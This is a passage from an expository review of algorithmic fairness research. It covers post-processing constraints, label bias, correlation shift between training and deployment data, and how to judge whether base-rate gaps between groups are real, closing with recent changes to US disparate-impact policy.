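A fairness method can appear to reduce accuracy for reasons other than biased labels. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied ThresholdOptimizer, a widely used program, to eight evaluations in areas such as criminal justice, lending, health and education. The program gives each group its own decision threshold without retraining the model. Narla had only the recorded labels, so the study can't show whether accuracy on the true labels rose or fell.

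The program was meant to reduce differences in selection rates. It did so in 9 of 14 cases where the difference had been above 0.2, and increased the difference in 3 of 4 cases where it had been below 0.05. But all five failures in the first set disappeared after one of two checks:

- Four involved tiny groups. The COMPAS test set contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and one of these groups had the highest or lowest rate in every comparison. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, the difference for one COMPAS model fell from 0.39 to 0.19, whereas the original measurement had shown a rise from 0.55 to 0.71.
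- The fifth came from choosing thresholds on the data that had trained the model. A random forest for student performance fitted those records almost perfectly, so the thresholds did not suit new students. With thresholds chosen on held-out data, the difference fell from 0.235 to 0.007 instead of rising to 0.363.

The three harmful results at the low end are less alarming than their number suggests, because the increases were 0.001, 0.011 and 0.022, and two of the results concerned types of business rather than groups of people. Five of the 14 high-disparity cases came from two evaluations that used the same law school data.

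The reported accuracy losses of up to 16 percentage points can't be attributed to fairness alone, because the program also changed the objective and Narla did not run an unconstrained model with the new one. The original models targeted overall accuracy, while the program chose thresholds to maximise balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the true negative rate. One credit model originally predicted default for under 4% of borrowers. After the adjustment, it predicted default for about 40% in every income group, although only 20% of borrowers defaulted. This brought the lowest and highest income groups close to parity, but the change in objective may account for much of the rise in predicted defaults.

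ABCFair also suggests that some reported performance losses come from a mismatch between method and task. On US census data about public health insurance, a method designed for scores matched the unconstrained model's AUC of 81.2% at every fairness limit tested. A method designed for yes/no decisions never exceeded 71.1% on the same task, even at the loosest limits.

Better information can also improve accuracy and fairness together. In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) studied the property values that US counties estimate to set taxes. An assessor who knows little about individual houses tends to value them too close to the local average, so the owners of cheap houses pay too much tax and the owners of expensive ones too little. Smith and colleagues count an assessment as fairer when it reduces this pattern, and they take the sale price as the correct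 value.

Their data covered 26 million sales from 2018 to 2023. They first compared models that used three facts about each property with models that used all the available facts. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 of 2,059 counties, and both improved in 907 of those. They then added census data about the neighbourhood to the counties' existing assessments. Both measures changed significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties. Both improved in 229 of those, and one improved while the other worsened in the remaining 9.

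More accurate assessments can be less fair. Of two models with the same average error, the one with the smaller squared error can be less fair if its estimates vary too little between cheap and expensive houses. Tax appeals can also improve accuracy while making assessments less fair. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals correct real errors, but mainly in favour of people with expensive houses.

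These results are consistent with the bounds on accuracy loss for correct labels, because Smith and colleagues imposed no fairness constraint and did not compare classifiers' selection or error rates across groups. They improved models that had used too little information, and they say that trade-offs may be more common where assessors already perform close to the best achievable standard.

### How much of a measured cost could wrong labels explain?

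If a fairness constraint lowers a classifier's measured accuracy by c, correcting the labels can erase that loss only if at least a share c/2 of all people have wrong labels and the constraint changed the decisions about them. When the constrained and unconstrained classifiers disagree about a person, exactly one of them is right. If that person's recorded label is wrong, correcting it makes the other classifier right instead, which changes the difference between their numbers of correct decisions by two. Correcting a label where the classifiers agree leaves the difference unchanged.

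In the worked case, the two classifiers disagree about group b's 500 strong applicants, 225 of whom are good workers with negative records. The constrained classifier makes 50 fewer correct decisions than the other when scored on the recorded labels, but 400 more when those 225 labels are corrected.

The limit shows which published accuracy losses could disappear if a few labels were wrong. On COMPAS, a method that equalised only selection rates lost one percentage point of accuracy, so wrong labels for 0.5% of defendants could be enough to explain the loss. Jiang and Dobriban lost seven points there when they also brought the PPVs together, and explaining that loss would take wrong labels for at least 3.5% of defendants. Suppose that 12% of white defendants reoffended without being recorded as reoffenders, the share needed to close the gap in recorded base rates. With ProPublica's mix of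 defendants, they would make up about 4.8% of the total. To explain the one-point loss, the constraint would have to have corrected wrong decisions for about a tenth of them. To explain the seven-point loss, it would have to have done so for almost three quarters, which is much less plausible.

Label bias is a weaker explanation for the accuracy lost on census data. Defrance and colleagues consider the census labels free of label bias, although the data may be biased in other ways. But Jiang and Dobriban's combined constraints also lowered accuracy at predicting income. Unequal incomes can reflect past discrimination even when they are recorded correctly, so correcting the records would not remove the loss.

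No study has yet measured how much of the trade-off in a real institution's decisions comes from wrong labels. Wick and colleagues found joint gains, and Ceccon and colleagues found damage from label flips, in experiments where they injected the bias themselves. Sariola and colleagues also injected bias for their results with doubled discrimination and unequal language skills, but not for their main result. SchoolPerformance provides the most direct evidence of a joint gain without injected bias, but its biased labels came from study participants rather than from teachers or admissions officers.

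## When the correlation differs between training and use

A fairness constraint can fail in practice even when the training labels are correct, because the people a classifier is used on may have different base rates from the people in its training data. An employer might train a classifier on applicants in one city and then use it to hire in another. If the gap between the groups' base rates is different in the second city, a classifier with the best possible trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the training data can be both less fair and less accurate there than another classifier would be.

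### A rule tuned to the wrong gap

The employer with perfect foresight from the earlier example selects 40% of each group. With base rates of 50% in group a and 30% in group b, it rejects a fifth of the good workers in group a and selects a seventh of the bad ones in group b. The employer then applies the same rule to 1,000 new applicants from each group, whose base rates are 45% and 35%. The overall share of good workers is still 40%, but the gap between the base rates has halved from 20 percentage points to 10.

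| | Training data | New applicants, same rule | New applicants, best rule under independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, group a | 40% | 36% | 40% |
| Selection rate, group b | 40% | 44% | 40% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 91% | 95% |

The old rule compensates for a larger gap than the new applicants have, so it now favours group b. It also makes 183 mistakes, when another rule could make only 100.

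Roh and colleagues define a correlation shift as any difference in the label-group correlation between two distributions. Their simulation, described earlier, compared artificial classifiers at a high and a low correlation. Each classifier had its own selection probability for each of the four combinations of label and group. The classifiers that did best on the highly correlated data did worse on the less correlated data than the best classifiers for that data.

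The definition also covers some harmless changes, because the correlation depends on group sizes as well as base rates. A change in the base rates matters for fairness, but if only the group sizes change, each group keeps its selection rate, error rates and predictive values.

### Which criteria survive

In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) study cases where the base rate in each group can change but the distribution of features given group and label stays the same. As with selection by group and label, a fixed classifier keeps its TPR and FPR in each group. Separation and equal opportunity therefore carry over to the new population, but independence and predictive parity can fail.

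The employer's imperfect classifier, with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in both groups, still meets separation when the gap between the groups' base rates halves. The difference in selection rates falls from 0.12 to 0.06, and the difference in PPV falls from 0.17 to 0.08.

Independence is more fragile. If Δp is the change in a group's base rate, a classifier can meet independence both before and after the shift only if

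Δp_a · (TPR_a − FPR_a) = Δp_b · (TPR_b − FPR_b).

When the marginals stay fixed, a change in the correlation raises one group's base rate and lowers the other's. If a classifier does better than random selection in both groups, its selection rate then rises in the first group and falls in the second. Any such classifier that met independence on its training data will therefore violate it after the shift.

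### Resampling to the new gap

Roh and colleagues change the training data to match the new gap before they apply a fairness method:

1. Collect a small sample of people from the new population, with their groups and labels. Calculate the gap in base rates and a margin of error.
2. Find new proportions for the four label-group classes that bring the gap within that margin. Among the possible solutions, choose the one with the smallest sum of squared changes. Group sizes and the overall share of positives may change only by a set amount, which was 10 percentage points in the experiments. The exact problem is hard to solve, so the researchers solve a simpler approximation.
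3. Draw a new training set, weighting each person by the new proportion of their class divided by the old one.
4. Train on this set with an existing fairness method.

If the marginals stay fixed, a gap of 0.1 determines all four counts in the running example:

| | Original | Resampled | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group a, positive | 500 | 450 | 0.90 |
| Group a, negative | 500 | 550 | 1.10 |
| Group b, positive | 300 | 350 | 1.17 |
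| Group b, negative | 700 | 650 | 0.93 |

The correlation falls from 0.20 to 0.10. An employer with perfect predictions who enforces independence on the resampled data could select 400 of group a's 450 good workers, all 350 of group b's good workers, and 50 of group b's bad workers. This is the 95% accurate rule from the first table.

Estimating the gap, the first step, can require more data than it seems to. Roh and colleagues prove that the estimate is within ε of the true gap with probability 1 − δ if the sample has at least 2 ln(4/δ)/ε² people from each group. For a margin of 0.1 and a probability of 95%, that is about 880 people per group. Even then, an estimate of 0.1 would give a range from 0 to 0.2, which includes the old gap, so the second step would leave the data unchanged. The formula is conservative, though, and a standard normal approximation gives the same margin with about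 190 people per group.

### How well resampling worked

Roh and colleagues trained logistic regressions on a synthetic dataset of 2,000 people and on two real datasets, COMPAS and Adult income, with sex as the sensitive attribute in both real ones. They resampled the test data so that its gap was half the training gap, and gave their method the exact test gap. They compared three fairness methods with and without their method's resampling. The table shows the results under independence for one of the three, FairBatch, which adjusts how often each group appears during training. Disparity is the largest difference between a group's selection rate and the overall rate.

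| Data | FairBatch alone: accuracy, disparity | With resampling | FairBatch trained on the test distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 82.1%, 0.048 | 83.6%, 0.003 | 83.8%, 0.003 |
| COMPAS | 64.7%, 0.038 | 64.8%, 0.027 | 65.9%, 0.012 |
| Adult | 82.5%, 0.017 | 82.4%, 0.008 | not reported |
| Adult, tested on newer census data | 64.3%, 0.128 | 69.4%, 0.068 | 70.4%, 0.044 |

Resampling also helped the other two methods, with a few exceptions. On COMPAS, for example, one of them became slightly less fair when it had to meet independence and separation together. Roh and colleagues also tried an older technique that removes as much of the gap from the training data as possible. This made FairBatch less fair on COMPAS, with a disparity of 0.094, probably because the test data still had half of the original gap.

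The last row of the table is the most realistic test, since the training data date from the 1990s and the test data from the 2010s. The researchers estimated the new gap from 1,000 people as 0.140, close to the true 0.147. But inflation had also made the label, an income above $50,000 in both datasets, more common. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 24% of people earned that much in 1994. In the paper's 2018 data, a classifier that gives everyone the same label is right 63.1% of the time, and FairBatch alone did barely better.

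The gain in this test is also hard to explain. Roh and colleagues say they used the margin of error from their formula. With 1,000 people and 90% confidence, that margin is at least 0.12. The range would then include the Adult gap of about 0.20, and the method should have left the data unchanged. They may have used a narrower range than they describe.

Resampling mattered most when the correlation changed a lot between training and testing. On artificial data whose test correlation was a tenth of the training correlation, it reduced FairBatch's disparity from 0.108 to 0.003. When the test correlation was higher than the training correlation, resampling still made the classifier fairer but lowered its accuracy.

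Wrong estimates of the correlation reduced the method's benefit. In one test, the true correlation was 60% of the training value, and the researchers gave the method values between 10% and 70%. Accuracy improved at every value tested, but fairness improved only at values above 30%. Too wide a range did no harm, because the method then behaved like FairBatch alone.

### Estimating the new gap without labels

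Asiaee and Aryan avoid the need for new labels by assuming that each group's TPR and FPR stay the same. The selection-rate formula then gives the new base rate:

p = (SR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

If the employer's classifier selects 47% of new applicants from group a and 41% from group b, their base rates must be 45% and 35% respectively. The method multiplies each applicant's odds of a positive label by the ratio of their group's new base-rate odds to its old base-rate odds. It then chooses a threshold for each group that equalises selection rates among the new applicants.

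They tested the method on Adult data that they had resampled to create different gaps:

| New base rates | Accuracy, unadjusted and adjusted | Difference in selection rates, unadjusted and adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 25% | 85.5%, 85.0% | 0.149, 0.004 |
| 15% and 40% | 84.6%, 82.1% | 0.189, 0.013 |

Requiring independence reduced accuracy less when the gap was smaller, as expected. Most of the improvement in fairness probably came from choosing thresholds on the new population. On artificial data, that step alone reduced the difference in selection rates from 0.106 to 0.023, and also correcting the probabilities reduced it to 0.020. The adjustment also increased the violation of separation from about 0.03 to 0.15.

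### When a constraint helps by itself

An employer may know nothing about the new population. Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, ask when a fairness constraint on the old data will still improve accuracy on the new. They begin with a constraint that equalises the groups' overall error rates and a shift that changes only the group sizes. If the unconstrained classifier has error rates e_a < e_b and the constrained one has error rate e in both groups, the constraint improves accuracy when a's share of the new population is below

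(e_b − e) / (e_b − e_a).

If the unconstrained model's error rate is 10% on a and 30% on the rest of the population, and the constrained model's is 18% on both, the constraint helps only when a makes up less than 60% of the new population. It helps at 50%, for example, but not at 80%.

For separation, the base rates may change too. Maity and colleagues assume that, among people with the same group and label, every classifier has the same error rates in both populations. They also assume that the best classifier for the new population meets separation. If the overall share of positives also stays the same, training under separation recovers that classifier, however much the mix of groups among positives and negatives changes. If the share of positives changes, training under separation can lower accuracy even though the best classifier meets separation.

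In the running example, the share of positives stays at 40%, but the two groups' base rates still differ by 0.1 in the new population. With that gap, the best imperfect classifier will usually violate separation, so the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem is most useful when the groups' base rates are equal in the new population.

Maity and colleagues tested this case by training on ordinary COMPAS and Adult data and testing on balanced samples. The balanced samples had the same overall share of positives as the original data, but equal base rates across four groups defined by sex and race. The results are averages over 100 runs.

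| | COMPAS, same distribution | COMPAS, balanced | Adult, same distribution | Adult, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without constraint | 66.8% | 63.4% | 84.7% | 84.8% |
| With separation | 66.0% | 65.2% | 84.3% | 85.2% |

The constraint lowered accuracy on data like the training set and raised it on the balanced data. The simulation with artificial people is less relevant to correlation shifts, because it changed the size of one group while keeping both base rates at 50%.

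### How much gaps vary by place and time

Ding and colleagues built prediction tasks from US census surveys, with separate datasets for each state and year from 2014 to 2018. When they trained an income classifier in one state and tested it in another, accuracy and fairness changed unpredictably. A classifier adjusted to select Black and white people at equal rates in one state could fail to do so elsewhere. The adjustment also reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in some states and by almost five in others.

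Changes over time were smaller. A national classifier trained on 2014 data became slightly less accurate by 2018, but the difference in its selection rates hardly changed, with or without a fairness adjustment. Roh and colleagues cite this work as evidence that bias differs between older and newer data. The work supports their concern about differences between places better than their concern about time, at least over four years.

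Longer periods may matter more. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) reports that income differences between men and women were small in many states in 2011 and had grown by 2019. If the comparison uses the fixed $50,000 cut-off, inflation could explain part of the growth, because the gap between the shares of men and women earning above a fixed amount can widen as more people pass it.

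In the same census data, *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) found that states differed mainly in people's features, while changes within a state over time were mainly in the label. Methods that assume features stay stable within each label and group may therefore work better for a new year than for a new state.

Few recent studies test natural shifts. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, trained income classifiers in California and tested them in 11 other states. With two existing fairness methods, the overall selection rate fell as the share of white residents rose. Their method, which trains for many possible group sizes, stayed closest to its target rate in every state. But it addresses changes in group size, not changes in the gap between groups. It also lost more accuracy than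 the other methods on the Adult dataset under the independence criterion. On *Face4FairShifts* (2025), a benchmark of face images that includes correlation shifts, current methods had difficulty staying fair and accurate across visual domains.

### Trusting the new labels

Resampling brings the training data closer to the gap in the new records, even if biased labels cause that gap. In the label-bias example, the true base rates are equal. If supervisors start marking down one in five of b's good workers instead of two in five, the recorded gap falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Resampling would then train the classifier for a gap of 0.1, although the true gap is still zero.

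The new sample must also represent everyone the classifier will classify. An employer that has outcomes only for the people it hired would measure the difference in PPV instead of the gap. For the imperfect classifier and the new applicants, it would get 0.08 instead of 0.10.

Resampling doesn't correct wrong labels in the old data, even if the new gap is correct. If 200 of b's 700 recorded negatives are actually good workers, resampling changes how many recorded negatives are in the training data, but on average two in seven of them are still good workers. The method suits training data in which some label-group classes are too common or too rare, provided the people within each class resemble those in the new population. Roh and colleagues say it works best when the features don't change, though they don't strictly require this.

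## How to judge whether a base-rate gap is real

A gap that reappears in new records may still be an artefact, because the same supervisors or the same admissions process may have produced both sets. In the employer's data, 50% of group a and 30% of group b did the job well. At least three explanations fit those figures, and they support using different fairness criteria.

| What happened | True base rates | What follows for the criteria |
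|---|---|---|
| The records are accurate | 50% and 30% | Equal selection rates force mistakes, even with perfect foresight; separation does not |
| Supervisors marked down two in five of b's good workers | 50% and 50% | Equal selection rates and equal TPRs are sound targets, but recorded FPRs mislead |
| Four in seven of b's good workers never entered the data | 50% and 50% | Equal TPRs and FPRs are sound targets, but equal selection rates in the sample overshoot |

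The records also fit a mixture of a real gap and biased marking. If b's true base rate is 40%, supervisors would produce the recorded 30% by marking down a quarter of its good workers. If it is 60%, they would have to mark down half. More records of the same kind can't show which is true, because they only measure the 30% more precisely. Anyone who chooses a criterion therefore relies on an assumption about how much of the gap is real.

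### Trusting the records or assuming equal groups

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, separate what a decision-maker wants to know about people from what anyone can measure. A college may want applicants with grit, but it sees only their answers to a survey about grit. It has to assume something about how the two relate, and Friedler and colleagues describe two common assumptions:

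- "What you see is what you get": the measurements are close to the truth, so a measured gap between groups is real.
- "We're all equal": the groups have nearly the same distribution of the true quality, so a large measured gap comes from the measuring.

Research on the SAT, a US admissions test, found that its verbal questions work differently for African American students. If so, a gap in scores does not reliably show a gap in ability.

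A college that trusts its measurements should treat applicants with similar measurements similarly, even if it then admits the groups at different rates. A college that assumes the groups are equal should admit them at equal rates. Friedler and colleagues show that neither procedure guarantees fairness if its assumption is wrong, and both can fail when the records exaggerate a real gap. Suppose the true base rates are 50% for group a and 40% for group b, but the recorded rates are 50% and 30%. Trusting the records would unfairly disadvantage group b, while equal selection rates would disadvantage group a by ignoring the real ten-point gap.

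Binns's *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) connects these assumptions to the statistical criteria. Someone who trusts the data can reasonably ask for calibration, which lets outcomes differ as much as the base rates do. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) describes a case where the data can't be trusted. If police arrest one group far more often for the same offences, a model trained on arrests will rate that group as riskier. Longer sentences for that group would be hard to justify if both groups reoffend equally often, but usually nobody can measure how often they do.

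### What the features can reveal

Base rates alone can't separate the accounts, but the features sometimes rule one out. Favier and colleagues work out what biased data must look like if it came from a fair world. They use the two fair worlds described earlier, one with equal base rates and one with equal chances given the features. (Their "We're All Equal" is the second of these, whereas Friedler's assumption of the same name concerns whole groups.)

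In the second employer's group b, 100 people have a score of 0.9, so 90% of people with such files have positive records. If supervisors marked down good workers in b at a uniform rate, that rate can't exceed 10%, because otherwise no type of file could reach 90%. The true base rate in b is then at most 0.3/0.9, or 33%. In group a, some files have a score of only 0.1, so supervisors can't have marked up more than 10% of a's bad workers, and a's true base rate is at least 44%. Uniform mislabelling therefore can't have produced this gap from equal base rates.

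In general, if a group's recorded base rate is p, its true base rate must satisfy

1 − (1 − p)/m₀ ≤ true base rate ≤ p/m₁,

where m₁ is the highest recorded probability of a positive label for any features in the group, and m₀ is the highest recorded probability of a negative one. This assumes that good workers are still likelier than bad ones to get a positive record. The range is 44% to 56% for group a and 22% to 33% for group b. Equal base rates are possible only if the ranges overlap.

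Selective sampling faces no such test. It multiplies a group's odds by a constant, and some constant will turn any base rate strictly between 0 and 1 into any other. The second employer's records thus remain compatible with a real gap and with missing people. Favier and colleagues derive a condition for each combination:

| Assumed fair world | If label bias acted | If selection bias acted |
|---|---|---|
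| Equal base rates | The groups' ranges for the true base rate overlap | No condition; always possible |
| Equal chances given the features | Plotted against each other, the two groups' recorded probabilities lie on a straight line | One group's recorded odds are a constant multiple of the other's |

They illustrate the conditions with an invented dataset of job candidates:

| Degree | Men with a positive label | Women with a positive label |
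|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 |
| All | 45 of 63 (71%) | 10 of 37 (27%) |

At every education level, the share of women with a positive label is two thirds of the men's. This is consistent with equally educated men and women having had equal chances of a positive label before someone withheld a third of the women's. Restoring those labels would raise the women's base rate to 41%, still 30 points below the men's, because fewer of the women have advanced degrees. Equal base rates don't fit the data, because the men's true rate would have to be 71% and the women's could be no higher than 41%.

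Another dataset invented by Favier and colleagues has recorded base rates of 56% and 44%. Mislabelling could have produced this gap from equal base rates, but the shared rate could be anything from 33% to 67%, so passing the test doesn't determine it. Passing also doesn't rule out a real difference that happens to fit the pattern, or mislabelling that depends on people's features. Favier and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions require exact probabilities and are too strict for real data. As a looser check, they suggest changing only the group in each person's record and seeing whether a model's old and new scores are strongly correlated.

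### Matching the cause of a gap to a criterion

Someone who knows how a spurious gap arose can use that knowledge to pick a criterion. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, start from a different ideal, counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would have received the same prediction as a member of the other group. Nobody can observe that directly. But Anthis and Veitch prove that, for certain causes of a gap, it is equivalent to one of the three criteria:

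| Cause of the gap | Example | Equivalent criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Race affects whether the authorities record a crime, but not whether a person commits it | Independence |
| Selection on the label | Illness and social status both affect who gets a lab test | Separation |
| Selection on the predictors | Financial history and group both affect who becomes a bank's customer | Sufficiency |

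A counterfactually fair predictor can use only the part of the features that group membership doesn't affect. Under measurement error, this part is unrelated to the group, so predictions based on it have the same distribution in both groups. When selection into the sample depends on the label, this part is linked to the group, but only through the label, so the link disappears when comparing people with the same label. When selection depends on the features, the features link the group to the label, so the link disappears when comparing people with the same score.

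A numerical example can show the match between selection on the predictors and sufficiency. Suppose that in both groups, a and b, 80% of people with a strong financial history repay their loans and 40% of people with a weak one do, and that group membership doesn't affect anyone's history. A bank's customers include 400 people with strong histories and 100 with weak ones from group a, and 200 with strong histories and 300 with weak ones from group b. The bank approves everyone with a strong history.

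| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded base rate | 72% | 56% |
| Selection rate | 80% | 40% |
| TPR | 89% | 57% |
| FPR | 57% | 18% |
| PPV | 80% | 80% |
| FOR | 40% | 40% |

The rule ignores the group, but sufficiency is the only fairness criterion it meets among the bank's customers. Equalizing selection rates on this sample would make the bank treat people with the same history differently.

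The theorem has three main conditions. First, nothing in the model may influence group membership. Second, the association between group and label must be "purely spurious", meaning that, once the group is known, only the features that group membership doesn't affect carry information about the label. Third, causal effects must not cancel each other exactly. An employer who sets a separate threshold for each group to equalise selection rates creates such a cancellation on purpose, so the theorem doesn't show that the resulting decisions are counterfactually fair.

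Anthis and Veitch tested the matches on the Adult income data. They assigned people at random to two artificial groups, changed the recorded race of most people in one of them, and then introduced each bias. Their predictor averages the predictions a person would get as a member of each group. The table shows the size of the remaining differences between the groups:

| Bias introduced | Independence | Separation | Sufficiency |
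|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.816 |
| Selection on the label | 0.132 | 0.002 | 0.223 |
| Selection on the predictors | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.004 |

In each case, the matching criterion held almost exactly and the others failed. With measurement error, the predictor was less accurate than an ordinary one on the biased data (77.0% against 82.8%) but more accurate on the unbiased data (82.0% against 80.3%). The experiment shows that the theorem holds when its conditions are met, which the random groups guaranteed.

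The theorem's conditions are the main difficulty in applying it to real cases. They exclude gaps that arise because group membership affects the outcome itself, for example through worse schooling, so the theorem can't show whether a gap is real. Anthis and Veitch also acknowledge that counterfactuals about race are ambiguous. For a Black defendant, the counterfactual might be a life with white parents in the same neighbourhood, or in a different neighbourhood with different schools.

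Baer and colleagues judge separation much more harshly because they start from a different causal graph. In their loan example, race affects credit ratings and ratings affect repayment, so the gap in repayment is real. Ratings then differ by race even among people who repaid. In a simple model of this kind, the lender can achieve separation only by rescaling the ratings by race and adding random noise to some people's predictions. Baer and colleagues find separation natural only when the label causes the features, as when being a programmer leads someone to visit a programming website. The lab tests fit that description because illness produces the test result, but most predictions are about outcomes that come after the features.

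### Evidence from outside the records

To tell the accounts apart, an employer needs data that the suspected bias could not have affected. It could accept a random sample of applicants from group b and assess their work twice, once through supervisors' ratings and once through a measure of output that supervisors don't control. The three accounts predict different results:

| Account | Good workers by supervisors' ratings | Good workers by output |
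|---|---|---|
| The gap is real | 30% | 30% |
| Supervisors mark down good workers | 30% | 50% |
| The employer turned good workers away | 50% | 50% |

With 100 random acceptances, each figure has a margin of error of up to 10 points. A sample of that size is enough to distinguish 30% from 50%, but not to identify a mixture reliably. Random acceptance also means hiring some people who will do badly, and a court could hardly release defendants at random. The results also cover only people who apply.

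A cheaper check is relabelling, in which new assessors who don't know anyone's group could review a sample of the recorded negatives. If supervisors wrongly recorded two in five of group b's good workers as negatives, about 29% of the group's recorded negatives are good workers. If the records are accurate, the assessors should find few good workers among either group's negatives. But assessors who rely on the supervisors' notes may repeat their errors, and relabelling can't detect people who never entered the data.

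An independently measured outcome can expose a bad label, as a separate measure of health did for the algorithm that predicted patients' costs. This works only if the bias in the label doesn't also affect the outcome. Sales figures, for example, won't reveal a supervisor's prejudice if the same supervisor gives group b the worst customers.

Audit studies, such as the résumé study described earlier, can reveal bias in labels that record a decision, such as callbacks. But because the researchers make the test applicants equivalent, these studies can't show whether the real applicants in each group are equally qualified.

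### Whether a real gap should count

Even solid evidence that a gap is real doesn't settle whether selection rates should reflect it. Bargh and colleagues warn against relying on equal selection rates alone. In their invented example, a bank preselects mortgage applications from two groups. A third of experienced workers repay on time, compared with a tenth of young workers. The bank selects 30% of each group, including 70% of those in each who will repay on time. But it also selects 26% of the young workers who won't repay on time, compared with only 10% of the experienced workers who won't. An audit of selection rates would miss this difference, and it would flag a bank with equal error rates, whose selection rates might be 43% for experienced workers and 34% for young workers.

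Bargh and colleagues note that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends comparing selection rates when assessing risk profiling, without explicitly mentioning error rates. They advise auditors to examine base rates first, both in the training data and among the people the model will assess. If a gap is real, equalising selection rates can misdirect help. In the diabetes example, some high-risk patients would miss tests.

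A real gap may itself be unjust. Friedler and colleagues allow a second reading of "we're all equal", in which the groups differ but a decision-maker should treat them as if they didn't, because the difference comes from circumstances such as the quality of local schools. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2021) develops this idea by distinguishing people's potential at birth from the abilities they later acquire. It discusses an example from Binns in which women have a worse record of repaying loans than men. Lenders may have been more lenient with men's late payments, which would make the records misleading, or women may more often be single parents, which would make the gap real. In both cases, women are disadvantaged by something they may not be responsible for, which is the moral argument for equal selection rates.

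Hertweck and colleagues argue that injustice alone does not justify independence. In their counterexample, poverty caused by discrimination forces one group to live near polluting factories, so more of its babies develop a severe disease. A prenatal treatment prevents the disease but causes monthly migraines, and a test predicts perfectly who needs it. Treating both groups at the same rate would mean withholding the treatment from someone who needs it or giving it to someone who doesn't, and nobody would be better off.

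Hertweck and colleagues also argue that independence can be the right criterion even when there has been no injustice. In their example, rescue drones save the most lives after a flood by going to the crowded city, where mostly one group lives, and neglecting the suburbs, where mostly the other group lives. They think fairness requires moving towards equal chances of rescue, even if this saves fewer people, though they consider this example less conclusive.

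The treatment example depends on perfect prediction and a treatment that harms people who don't need it. Jobs and loans usually benefit whoever gets them, and predictions about them are uncertain, so rejected applicants may have a complaint that nobody has in the medical case. Hertweck and colleagues reply that admission to a university that is too demanding can also harm a student. They suggest judging a criterion by how the decisions distribute benefits and harms, as well as by what caused the gap. Bargh and colleagues favour removing the social causes of the gap, which would also remove the conflict between independence and separation.

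US law has long given selection rates a special role, but federal agencies are now retreating from this approach. Under the four-fifths rule, in guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) introduced in 1978, an employer may face a discrimination claim if one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. The employer could defend the practice by showing a legitimate business purpose, unless the plaintiff identified a less discriminatory alternative. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on such "disparate impact" are unconstitutional (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). The White House has received a proposal to rescind the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The Federal Trade Commission will no longer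 bring disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, a policy change that Appel (2026) covered in August in *FTC pares back disparate impact*. The Justice Department's opinion doesn't repeal the civil rights statute or bind the courts. But it would require plaintiffs to show that the employer's practice, rather than outside factors, caused the disparity, which would make the origin of a base-rate gap a central legal question.
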